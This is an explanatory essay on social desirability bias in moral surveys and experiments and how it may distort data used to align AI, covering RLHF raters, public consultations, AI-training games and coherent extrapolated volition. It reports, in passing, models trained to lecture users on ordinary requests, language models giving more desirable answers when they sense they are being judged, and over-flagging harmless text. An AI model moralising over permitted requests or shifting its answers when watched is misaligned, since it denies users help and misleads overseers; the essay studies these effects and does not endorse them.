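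Suppose saving the life is worth €95 to Bob and €150 to Alice, and Bob would pay €6 to be taken for someone like Alice. In a single choice at €100, giving costs Bob only €5 more than he thinks it is worth, so some people like him will give. On the price list, Alice says yes to every sum up to €150, so Bob has to do the same to pass for her. The computer has a 27.5% chance of picking a sum between €95 and €150, in which case he overpays by €27.50 on average. His expected cost is about €7.60, more than the €6 the image is worth to him, so he answers the list honestly and refuses at €100. When people care only a little about their image, single choices therefore inflate giving more than price lists do.

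When people care a lot about looking good, a price list exaggerates their generosity more than a single choice does, because they can look extremely generous for less money. Someone who gives in a single choice at €150 loses €150 for certain. On the list, he can say yes to €150 and every other sum and lose only €100 on average, because the computer may pick a small one. If he says yes only up to €150, he may pay nothing, because the computer may pick a larger sum.

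Bénabou and colleagues tested the prediction on 697 people in Bonn. Participants chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, which saves one life on average. In the low-visibility version, another participant handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so not even the researchers could link a choice to a person. In the high-visibility version, participants had to read their decision aloud to a committee of three. The table shows the share who gave up €100 to save a life.

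| | Single choice | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 59% | 48% |
| High visibility | 63% | 72% |

As predicted, the gap between the methods reversed when choices were visible. The gap just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in both conditions. Visibility raised giving by 24 points on the price list and by 4 in the single choice, and the evidence for this difference is stronger. Bénabou and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a university shop voucher, which has no moral significance, and found no clear difference between the methods.

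The results fit the theory a little less well than they seem to. Saying yes to everything on this list costs €100 on average, the same as giving in a single choice at €100, so the list is no cheaper for someone who wants to look as generous as possible. With only two kinds of people and very strong image concerns, the model predicts that everyone gives at €100 under both methods. The model can produce the reversal at that price only if the population is more varied, an assumption that is realistic but harder to test.

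The choices were also only partly real, because the researchers carried out the decisions of just one pair per session, or about one participant in ten. Giving up €100 therefore cost a participant about €10 on average. This probably made everyone more generous, but it applied to both methods, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

Some participants also refused every sum on the price list, up to €200, and so seemed to regard a life as beyond price. With low visibility 26% did this, and with high visibility 44% did. At least some of them were apparently responding to the committee, so refusal alone doesn't identify strict followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that some things have a dignity and no price. Bénabou and colleagues treat 26% as an upper limit on the share of true Kantians in the group.

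### Why people give less when nobody knows them

An audience might make people more generous by changing what they think is right, or by making them care more about doing it. Krysowski and Tremewan (2020), in *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave*, separated these effects using a dictator game, in which givers chose how to divide €10 with recipients. Some recipients saw the giver's photograph and first name, and others learned only the amount. Givers who knew they would be identified gave €3.88 on average, and most often €5. Anonymous givers gave €2.18 on average, and most often nothing. When the researchers photographed givers but didn't show anyone the pictures, those givers behaved like the anonymous ones.

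Krysowski and Tremewan then asked other people to rate how socially appropriate each possible split was, and paid them if they chose the most common rating. This encourages people to report what they think others consider acceptable instead of their own opinion. Raters did not consider selfish splits more acceptable when the giver was anonymous. If anything, they were slightly stricter, mainly because of the women's ratings.

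Anonymous givers were willing to pay less to do the appropriate thing. From givers' choices, Krysowski and Tremewan estimated that anonymous givers would sacrifice €5.11 to move from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one, compared with €6.82 for identified givers. In the terms used earlier for misreporting, the perceived norm N stayed about the same under anonymity, while a, the cost of departing from it, fell.

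The estimates come from only 81 givers, and other studies have found weaker or opposite effects of visibility. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* reports that revealing givers' decisions to recipients did not substantially change what they gave. Krysowski and Tremewan cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and Muren in which economics students gave more when paid in private than when paid in front of several hundred classmates. A referee of that paper suggested that a future economist might want to seem selfish. If so, visibility pushes people towards what they think their audience admires, even when that isn't generosity.

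### Is there a true moral preference?

When a government wants to know how much a public good is worth, there is a good argument for treating what a person chooses when nobody is watching as her true preference. In Bénabou and colleagues' model, whatever one person gains by looking generous, others lose by looking mean in comparison. Counting the gains without the losses would overstate what the public good is worth to everyone together.

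But people still care about their self-image when they choose in private. Even with sealed envelopes, a participant in Bonn could have given up the €100 to keep thinking of herself as a good person, and no experiment can remove that motive. It also isn't clear that researchers should want to remove it, since wanting to be able to respect oneself is a large part of what many people mean by having morals.

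Private choices may also reveal weakness more than values. An anonymous giver who keeps the whole €10 may agree with the raters that this is inappropriate, and feel that she has lapsed. If so, she acts closer to her own standard when she is identified than in private. Someone else might resent the pressure of the photograph and stand by the selfish split. A researcher couldn't tell these two people apart by the amounts they give, and would have to ask them, which means relying on self-reports again.

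This matters little for predicting behaviour. A charity that collects donations in public should study public choices, and a phone company that wants to know how often customers return misdirected money should study exactly that. It does matter when someone wants a single number for how much people value a life, to use in untested settings. In Bonn, the share of people who would give up €100 to save a life was 48%, 59%, 63% or 72%. All four figures accurately describe what people chose, so repeating the experiment with more people would make each figure more precise without showing which one to use.

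## What happens when people's moral answers are used to train AI?

Companies that train AI systems collect people's moral judgments, as the researchers in Bonn did, but use them to shape models that millions of people talk to. They do this mainly by paying people to rate a model's answers, writing principles themselves, and consulting the public. People's wish to look good could distort all three, but researchers have hardly tested for this, so most of the case for it is inferred from ordinary surveys.

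### Rating a model's answers

Most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how it works. A rater reads a request and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model assumes that

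share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)).

Suppose a user wants help calling in sick to watch a football match. Answer A lectures her about honesty, and answer B writes the message. The raters' private preferences are evenly split, but some who prefer B pick A because they think a decent person would. If A gets 70% of the picks, its score will be higher than B's by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, though the two scores should be equal.

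The effect on the model depends on how hard the developer trains it to raise the score. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(β × score), where a larger β means harder training. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it will lecture 70% of the time when β is 1 and 93% of the time when β is 3. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small errors in this way. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a bias that moved A's share from 45% to 55% would reverse the label. Hiring more raters averages out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most of them share.

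Raters could easily meet all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions for biased answers. They know a company will see their picks, and the website that pays them links the picks to an account. The instructions often indicate what the company considers a good answer, and a rater whose picks look wrong may fear losing work. But she is judging a machine's answer rather than confessing to anything, so she has less to hide than someone who cheated on a test. If she applies the company's standard because it asked her to, she isn't misreporting, but her picks reflect the company's values more than her own.

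She might also enjoy answer B and still think that an AI for everyone should give answer A. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that choosing between two answers doesn't let people separate what they like from what they think is good for society. A choice that looks like self-presentation may therefore be a sincere opinion about the public good. Nobody appears to have compared how people rate the same answers in public and in private, so the 70% in the example could be far too high or too low.

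### Principles and consultations

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI describes how it writes the document in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback, internal problems, changes in safety policy and new products prompt most updates.

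Here the company itself might want to look good. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, and one of the goals it lists is to maintain its "license to operate", so the authors presumably had customers and regulators in mind. But OpenAI presents the document as a target, usually up to about three months ahead of what its models do, rather than as a self-report. OpenAI has released tests that compare its models with the text, but a gap wouldn't show that the authors were insincere, because training may lag behind the document. There is no record of what the authors privately think the models should do.

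Public consultations ask outsiders instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a research paper from Anthropic, says the company ran one because a small number of developers set the values of most AI models. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" People could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for group deliberation. The 2024 paper describes how the researchers turned the results into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. The public agreed with Anthropic's own constitution in some areas and not in others.

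Voting for an honest chatbot requires no sacrifice and sounds good, much like the Tanzanian farmers' promises to return money. But the vote is about how a chatbot should behave, so a habitual liar can cast it sincerely. Her vote would show social desirability bias only if she wanted a different chatbot, such as one that flatters her.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about specific answers instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec as a result,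 and postponed or rejected others.

The 80% may partly reflect how OpenAI made the comparison. The model that ranked the answers had already trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI also lists limitations such as the small sample and the requirement to read English, but it does not list self-presentation. Self-presentation could matter because participants had to justify their rankings. Someone who would like a chatbot to write erotica might rank that answer low to avoid writing a defence of it. But having to explain might also make people more careful, as giving their names did in Lelkes and colleagues' experiments, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

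Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written in their own words for an imaginary AI, as part of a dataset called PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the instructions. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. The instructions averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences.

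A person who wanted to sound sensible would also ask for truthfulness. PRISM includes people's ratings of chatbot answers too, so researchers could check whether those who asked for the truth rated truthful answers more highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't make this comparison. They argue that models still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want, but the reason may be that accuracy is hard to achieve, even when developers know people want it.

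### When people know that an AI is learning from them

Some experiments have tested whether people change their behaviour when that behaviour will be used to train an AI. Most use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer means giving up money.

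Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants responded to offers from an AI or from other people, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants rejected more unfair offers than the others, even when they would gain nothing from a fairer AI. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports that the effect held even when participants expected nobody in the study to face the AI they trained.

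Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) describe two early experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. The last column of the table shows how much less often the trainers accepted unfair offers than people who had been told nothing about training. The figures are in standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics.

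| Experiment | Whom the AI would face later | Trainers | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Second | Other people | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

These effects are moderate. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a random trainer would have accepted fewer unfair offers than a random non-trainer about 60% of the time in the first experiment and 67% to 69% in the second. In the second experiment, people were as willing to pay for an AI that would be fair to strangers as for one that would be fair to themselves. Trainers in that experiment also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, probably because they rejected more offers of $4.

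Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little, though, because the researchers paid them only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the computer picked that round, and about 0.6 cents on average. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might act differently with more at stake.

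In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues also invited participants back to play and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI the first time still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that rejecting unfair offers had become a habit, although people might also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. If it was a habit, asking people to train an AI can change the behaviour that the developer is trying to record.

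It isn't clear why people did this. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, said that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Another possible explanation is that some trainers in the 2023 experiment acted differently because they felt watched, as the Bonn participants did in front of a committee. Unlike the other participants, trainers saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. An experiment that showed people the webcam picture without mentioning training could test this.

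How a developer should read the data depends on the motive. Someone who rejects $2 to look principled is showing social desirability bias, while someone who rejects it so that the AI will learn to be fair is accurately telling the developer how she thinks an AI should behave. Either way, her choices are a poor guide to what she does when no AI is learning from her.

Treiman and colleagues' next experiments make a financial motive less likely. This time the AI would learn to respond to offers, and participants or other people would later make offers to it. A participant who cared only about money would accept everything, earning more now and teaching the AI to accept her own low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) infer in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train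 an AI. The result suggests that participants weren't calculating how to earn more, but people can also think carefully and decide to give up a few cents for fairness.

### When awareness changes nothing

In another experiment, knowing that a choice would affect strangers through an AI did not change what people chose. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, paired participants and had one member of each pair, the dictator, choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money. One option always paid the dictator at least as much as the other. An algorithm then learned from these choices, predicted what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and carried out its prediction for real money.

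Klockmann and colleagues compared this basic version with four others. In some, the algorithm also decided for a later pair of participants, and in some, the dictator had a 50% chance of getting the receiver's share of what the algorithm allocated.

| Version | Did the algorithm affect a later pair? | Could the dictator's share be swapped? | Dictators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | Yes | No | About as selfish as in the basic version |
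| Offspring | Yes, and the current pair received a percentage of the later pair's earnings | No | About as selfish as in the basic version |
| Switch | No | Yes | More equal than in the basic version |
| Offspring Switch | Yes, with the same percentage | Yes | Less selfish than in Offspring or Switch |

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people take responsibility for what they teach an AI only when its choices might harm them too. But some dictators may just have been reducing their own risk. Suppose an algorithm has learned to give the dictator €9 and the receiver €3. With a 50% chance of a swap, the dictator gets either €9 or €3, while an algorithm that has learned to split equally gives her €6 for certain. A cautious person would prefer the second algorithm even if she cared nothing about the receiver. Caution can't explain everything, because dictators were less selfish in Offspring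 Switch than in Switch, where they already faced the risk of a swap.

These results seem to conflict with those of Treiman and colleagues, whose participants gave up money for an AI that only strangers would meet. One likely reason is that the two experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, including people in the basic version, knew that their choices would train an algorithm. The experiment therefore shows the effect of learning that training affects more people, not the effect of learning that one is training an AI. The games also differ. A responder who rejects a $2 offer punishes someone who has treated her badly, whereas a dictator who chooses the equal split gives up money unprovoked. Developers who tell people about AI training could therefore change their answers a lot or not at all, depending on the task.

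### Giving the same moral answer twice

A wish to look good can distort a person's moral view only if she has one. Developers usually ask each question once, so they can't tell a settled view from a passing one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

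The second study described patients by how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many elderly dependents they had, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were. In three cases nearly everybody chose the same patient, and each person gave her own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the three contested cases, people gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, her answers on two separate occasions will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

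Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate of changed answers in controversial cases as 10% to 18%, but across their two studies, the rate for the six cases they designed to be controversial ranged from 5% to 14%. The analysis also left out the 41 of 112 recruits who gave fewer than half of the requested answers, and who may have been less careful than the rest.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less consistent when the two patients were nearly tied by the person's own standards. They estimated those standards from the same person's choices, which produces part of this link, but the link is consistent with the longer response times.

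The problem may be larger for developers who want an AI to decide as a particular person would. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and used it to decide every possible case. In the second study, models trained on two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of cases, only slightly more than models trained on two different people (73%). When they replaced the participants with a fixed rule, the models still agreed on only 89% of cases, so about half of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to 60 choices.

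Wavering is different from social desirability bias, since someone who always hides her real view would look stable. But the two may interact, because a slight wish to look good could easily change the answer of someone who is torn and would hardly affect someone who is sure. Like the vignettes about the absent mother or father, however, this format lets a participant who thinks obese patients deserve a kidney less act on that view without saying so.

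### Ratings that contradict each other

People who rate AI answers contradict themselves too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale, using PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

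Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 contradictions in PRISM where the two items were identical. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of them and formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed only one to a genuine but unsettled view. This supports Blair and colleagues' point that people often answer questions on which they hold no particular attitude.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also judged requests to be less harmful, scoring them about 13 points lower than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They don't know whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

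Filtering out inconsistent raters could make social desirability bias worse. A rater who wants to look responsible might score almost every request near 100. Her scores would be very consistent, partly because scores at the end of the scale have little room to vary, so the filter would keep her. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a genuine preference should also predict what a person chooses to do. Checking for that might expose her, but their experiments test only consistency.

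Other recent work also does not measure self-presentation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during work might distort her ratings and how that distortion might persist through training. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign raters to judge the same answers either anonymously or under a name the company can see, and compare the ratings. As with the phone and web answers about trust in Norwegian councils, a difference would show that the audience matters, but not which ratings were sincere.

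Human ratings may matter less in future as developers train models more on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this possibility but say that ratings remain central to safety training, where questions of value are most common.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers save money by having a language model answer surveys in place of people. They describe an imaginary respondent, including her age, race and politics, and ask how she would answer. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, did this 5,441 times for each of three models, to match the number of people in a 2020 American election survey. On ten questions about topics such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance, the models chose socially desirable answers more often than the real respondents had.

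Chapala and colleagues tried four ways of changing the prompt. Asking the models to be sincere or to reason analytically brought no consistent benefit, and reversing the meaning of the questions gave mixed results. Most of the improvements might not carry over to other questions. Only rewording the questions neutrally and in the third person ("How would this respondent assess...") reliably reduced the bias, bringing two of the three models closer to the human answers.

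Chapala and colleagues measured success by how closely the models' answers matched what people had told the pollsters. If those people had already adjusted their answers to be more socially desirable, a perfectly corrected model would reproduce their bias. On every question where Chapala and colleagues could identify a desirable answer, it was also the more left-wing one, so the models may partly be showing a political lean. They suspect that much of the bias comes from developers training models not to express harmful stereotypes. They also cite Salecha and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models give more desirable answers when the context suggests that someone is judging them.

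Language models can also replace the people who label data. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets and compared their labels with existing reference labels. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets in a different set as hate speech. In a set of tweets about abortion, 68% opposed it, but the three models labelled only 28% to 44% as opposed, mostly because they labelled too many as neutral. None of the four prompts tested fixed these errors across the models.

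Kotte calls all this social desirability bias, on the theory that one model avoids an unpleasant label while another applies it too readily to avoid seeming permissive. A theory that can explain errors in both directions is hard to refute, and the three models differ in so many ways that the study can't isolate the cause. All the models in these two studies are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

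Newer models still need checking. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in the hate speech set were hateful, but it missed 32% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 24% of the rest. The errors cancelled out, as they did in Höglinger and Jann's roll-a-six game. Kotte recommends testing a model on a sample with trusted labels before using it on a large scale. For moral questions, though, those labels usually come from people, who may have had reasons to distort them.

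## Should AI follow what people say, what they do, or what they would endorse?

Bursztyn and colleagues report that 65% of the Tanzanian farmers said they would return money sent to them by mistake, and 32% did. An AI system that managed people's mobile payments by copying the majority would return misdirected money if it learned from the survey, but keep it if it learned from the farmers' conduct.

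Few developers copy majorities so directly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more common approach, which infers how much people value each option from how often they choose it. It uses the reward-model formula, but multiplies each value by a factor β, which here measures how reliably people pick what they value more. For two options this gives

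ln(share who return / share who keep) = β × (value of returning − value of keeping).

If β is 1, returning the money is worth 0.62 units more than keeping it when we infer values from the survey, but 0.75 units less when we infer them from conduct. A system trained hard to pursue the inferred value will nearly always return the money if its developer used the survey, and nearly always keep it if she used conduct.

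*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Social desirability bias matters most to the choice between four broader positions: that AI should follow what people say they value, what their choices suggest they value, what they would endorse on reflection, or rules suited to the system's job.

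### What people say

Someone who wants the system to learn from the survey can argue that the bias helps. The illustrative formula for a respondent's answer y, her true conduct y* and the norm she perceives, N, can be rearranged as

y − N = [b / (a + b)] × (y* − N),

so her answer is always closer to the norm than her conduct is. The volunteer who worked two hours and said four is two hours short of her peers' standard instead of four. She has misled a developer who wants to know what people do. But if he wants to know what they think people ought to do, her exaggeration has brought him closer to it. Similarly, a farmer who promised to return the money and then kept it still named the standard that he would presumably want a stranger to meet with his own money.

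Gabriel gives a related argument for following moral beliefs. Shared ideals help communities cooperate, and a system that follows them is less likely to serve malicious goals. He also points out that an AI can only follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true.

If the developer wants to know the norm, though, they should ask about the norm. The Tanzanian survey asked farmers what they would do, so the 65% reflects a mix of their standards, their predictions of their own behavior, and their wish to look good.

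People may also profess standards that they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes the private preference a person would express without social pressure from the public preference she conveys to others. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes a definition of preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Lomasky, a political philosopher who reviewed Kuran's book on the subject, highlights Kuran's analyses of the sudden collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe and the survival of the Indian caste system for centuries.

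Suppose that 70 of 100 villagers privately reject a caste rule, but 50 of those 70 say they support it because they fear their neighbours. A survey would find 80% support. An AI system trained on the survey would enforce a rule that most of the village rejects, and villagers who saw this would have another reason to think their doubts unusual. Krysowski and Tremewan's method, which pays people for giving the most common rating, wouldn't help, because it would reward the villagers for reporting that the rule is popular.

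People under no threat may profess a demanding standard to gain status, since condemning selfishness requires no sacrifice. Dong and colleagues found signs of this. People who cared a lot about status judged a selfish choice more harshly when somebody else had made it.

A defender of stated values can reply that people misreport their values only under pressure, and that the pressure is much stronger on some subjects than others. Few people who condemn theft privately approve of it, since even thieves object when someone steals from them. The developer could also ask people about a standard both in public and in private, and rely on the answers where they agree. This reply works well for theft and fraud, but less well for caste, sex or religion, where people may doubt that any survey is private.

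A language model may also learn what people say without any survey, because it trains on their writing. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked 2,907 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and hardship at work. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. But the respondents were only saying which life they would prefer, and many may live differently.

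### What people do

People who trust choices over words do so because choosing means giving something up. On their view, a farmer who keeps the money wants it more than he wants to be honest with a stranger, and a developer who overrides that choice because of the farmer's survey answer is favouring what he tells interviewers over what he wants. Gabriel adds that an AI system can observe behaviour directly, respond to it in real time, and learn to avoid doing things that nobody wants.

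But people's conduct also includes their lapses. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who don't wear a seatbelt but believe life is priceless, and people who say relationships matter more than income but take the better-paid job. They argue that revealed preferences are "not automatically superior" to stated ones. For example, economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but people who take such jobs may be unusual, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk.

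*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because someone may click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. Gabriel also warns that some people want to see others fail, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, so a system that learned from their choices would keep giving them little.

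Another problem with the formula for inferring values from choices is that choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. For the farmers, that product is −0.75. This fits people with a β of 1 who value keeping the money 0.75 units more than returning it, but it fits equally well people with a β of −1 who value returning it 0.75 units more and tend to do the opposite. The second description is implausible, but the choices can't rule it out. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either.

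Weakness of will is a more realistic version of the same problem. Suppose the farmers value returning the money 0.5 units more than keeping it, but seeing it in their accounts adds a temptation worth 1.25 units. The result is again −0.75. To separate values from temptation, the developer has to assume something about how people go wrong, and she can't infer that assumption from the choices alone.

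Defenders of revealed preferences can reply that people also act on their regrets. Someone might send the money back a week later, or delete a gambling app the morning after using it, so a longer record of behavior reveals some weakness of will. But that record misses people who never get the chance to undo what they did, or who feel bad and do nothing. It also contains little evidence about rare situations such as emergencies, which, as Gabriel points out, may matter a great deal morally.

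### Learning from how people lie

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that the missing assumption could come from the way people lie. He starts by asking how an onlooker can tell from an irrational person's grimaces and hesitations that she is claiming values she doesn't have, if nobody can infer her values from her behaviour.

He answers that each person has a model of her own values and uses much the same model to interpret other people. Values therefore feel like facts, and lying about them produces the same signs as lying about facts. Developers could train an AI to detect lies about factual matters, where they know the truth, and then run it on many moral statements. Statements the AI flagged as likely lies would count less as evidence of what people value.

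Validation studies could supply some of the training material, because they contain many false denials of misconduct, such as those by tax-evading firms in Kampala. But even a perfect detector would catch Ana, the student who remembers copying and denies it, and miss Ben, who sincerely believes he didn't cheat.

That may be acceptable for Armstrong's purpose. He defines a person's values by her own model of them, so if Ben sincerely believes that he values honesty, he does. The detector would still be no use for finding out how often people like Ben cheat.

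A detector of insincere statements would also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 moral statements are insincere, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the sincere ones. It flags 16 insincere statements and 8 sincere ones. Removing them cuts the insincere share from 20% to about 5% (4 of the remaining 76), but the 8 sincere statements are unlikely to be a random selection. People who admit to an unpopular view may hesitate because they are afraid. If the detector treats hesitation as a sign of insincerity, it could remove the honest dissenters, whom preference falsification has already made scarce.

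### What people would endorse on reflection

A person might correct both false professions and weakness of will if she could see them clearly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want after correcting such errors. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his decision but not his wish.

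Yudkowsky extends this to people's characters. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. He calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane". On this view, a farmer who kept the money may have expressed his deeper wish more accurately in his survey answer than in what he did with his phone.

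Relying on what people would endorse if they were informed and consistent corrects more errors than relying on what they say or do, but developers can't observe those hypothetical judgments. Gabriel also notes, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, that a fully informed and consistent person can still have cruel or self-destructive aims.

Social desirability bias seems to threaten the view that AI should follow what people would endorse, because a developer would presumably have to ask people who they wish they were. Describing an ideal self is even easier than exaggerating a past donation, so these answers may be the most flattering of all.

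Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the problem in principle, because the AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind. In another example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it doesn't count the killing among his wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to the conditions. Under those conditions, Carlson and colleagues' participants would learn how little they had really given, and only then form their wishes.

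Nobody can build such a model of a person today, so developers who want people's considered opinions have to ask them to think harder and report their conclusions, which brings back social desirability bias.

We also don't know what people would do if they saw their own record. A man who thinks he is generous and learns that he gave very little might decide to give more, or he might decide that generosity matters less than he thought. Schwitzgebel and Rust suspected something like this of the ethicists whose views on voting matched their habits. To allow for such cases, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop or ask for help when a person's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable ("spread") or too self-contradictory ("muddle").

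### Cruelty that survives reflection

Fred is a fairly easy case because he would rather not be a murderer. The researcher David Althaus worries about people who would still want to hurt others after any amount of reflection. He is most concerned about people with malevolent traits such as sadism or spite who approve of those traits in themselves, and about followers of fanatical ideologies. Fanatics often regard doubt as evil, so they may refuse to reflect at all.

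Althaus thinks these people are more dangerous than selfish ones. Someone who only wants wealth has no particular interest in others' suffering, and might accept payment to avoid causing it. A sadist, or someone who believes sinners deserve torment, may want the suffering itself.

Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry by asking what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, even after extrapolation. The rest might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds, which he calls "a real possibility". His main reply is that people who think the rest of humanity is rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that this better picture comes from a human mind, so the extrapolation can draw on it. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it.

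Requiring agreement also gives some protection, since a cruel minority can't produce agreement on cruelty. But Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A small group of committed sadists could therefore have more influence than it would in a simple majority vote, at least in blocking what others want.

Surveys probably miss many of the people who would endorse cruelty on reflection. If 4% of people would do so and three-quarters of them hide it, a survey will find only 1%, assuming everyone else answers accurately. This wouldn't mislead an AI that could model minds, but it could mislead the people who decide beforehand whether it is safe to include everybody's values and how much power a Last Judge needs.

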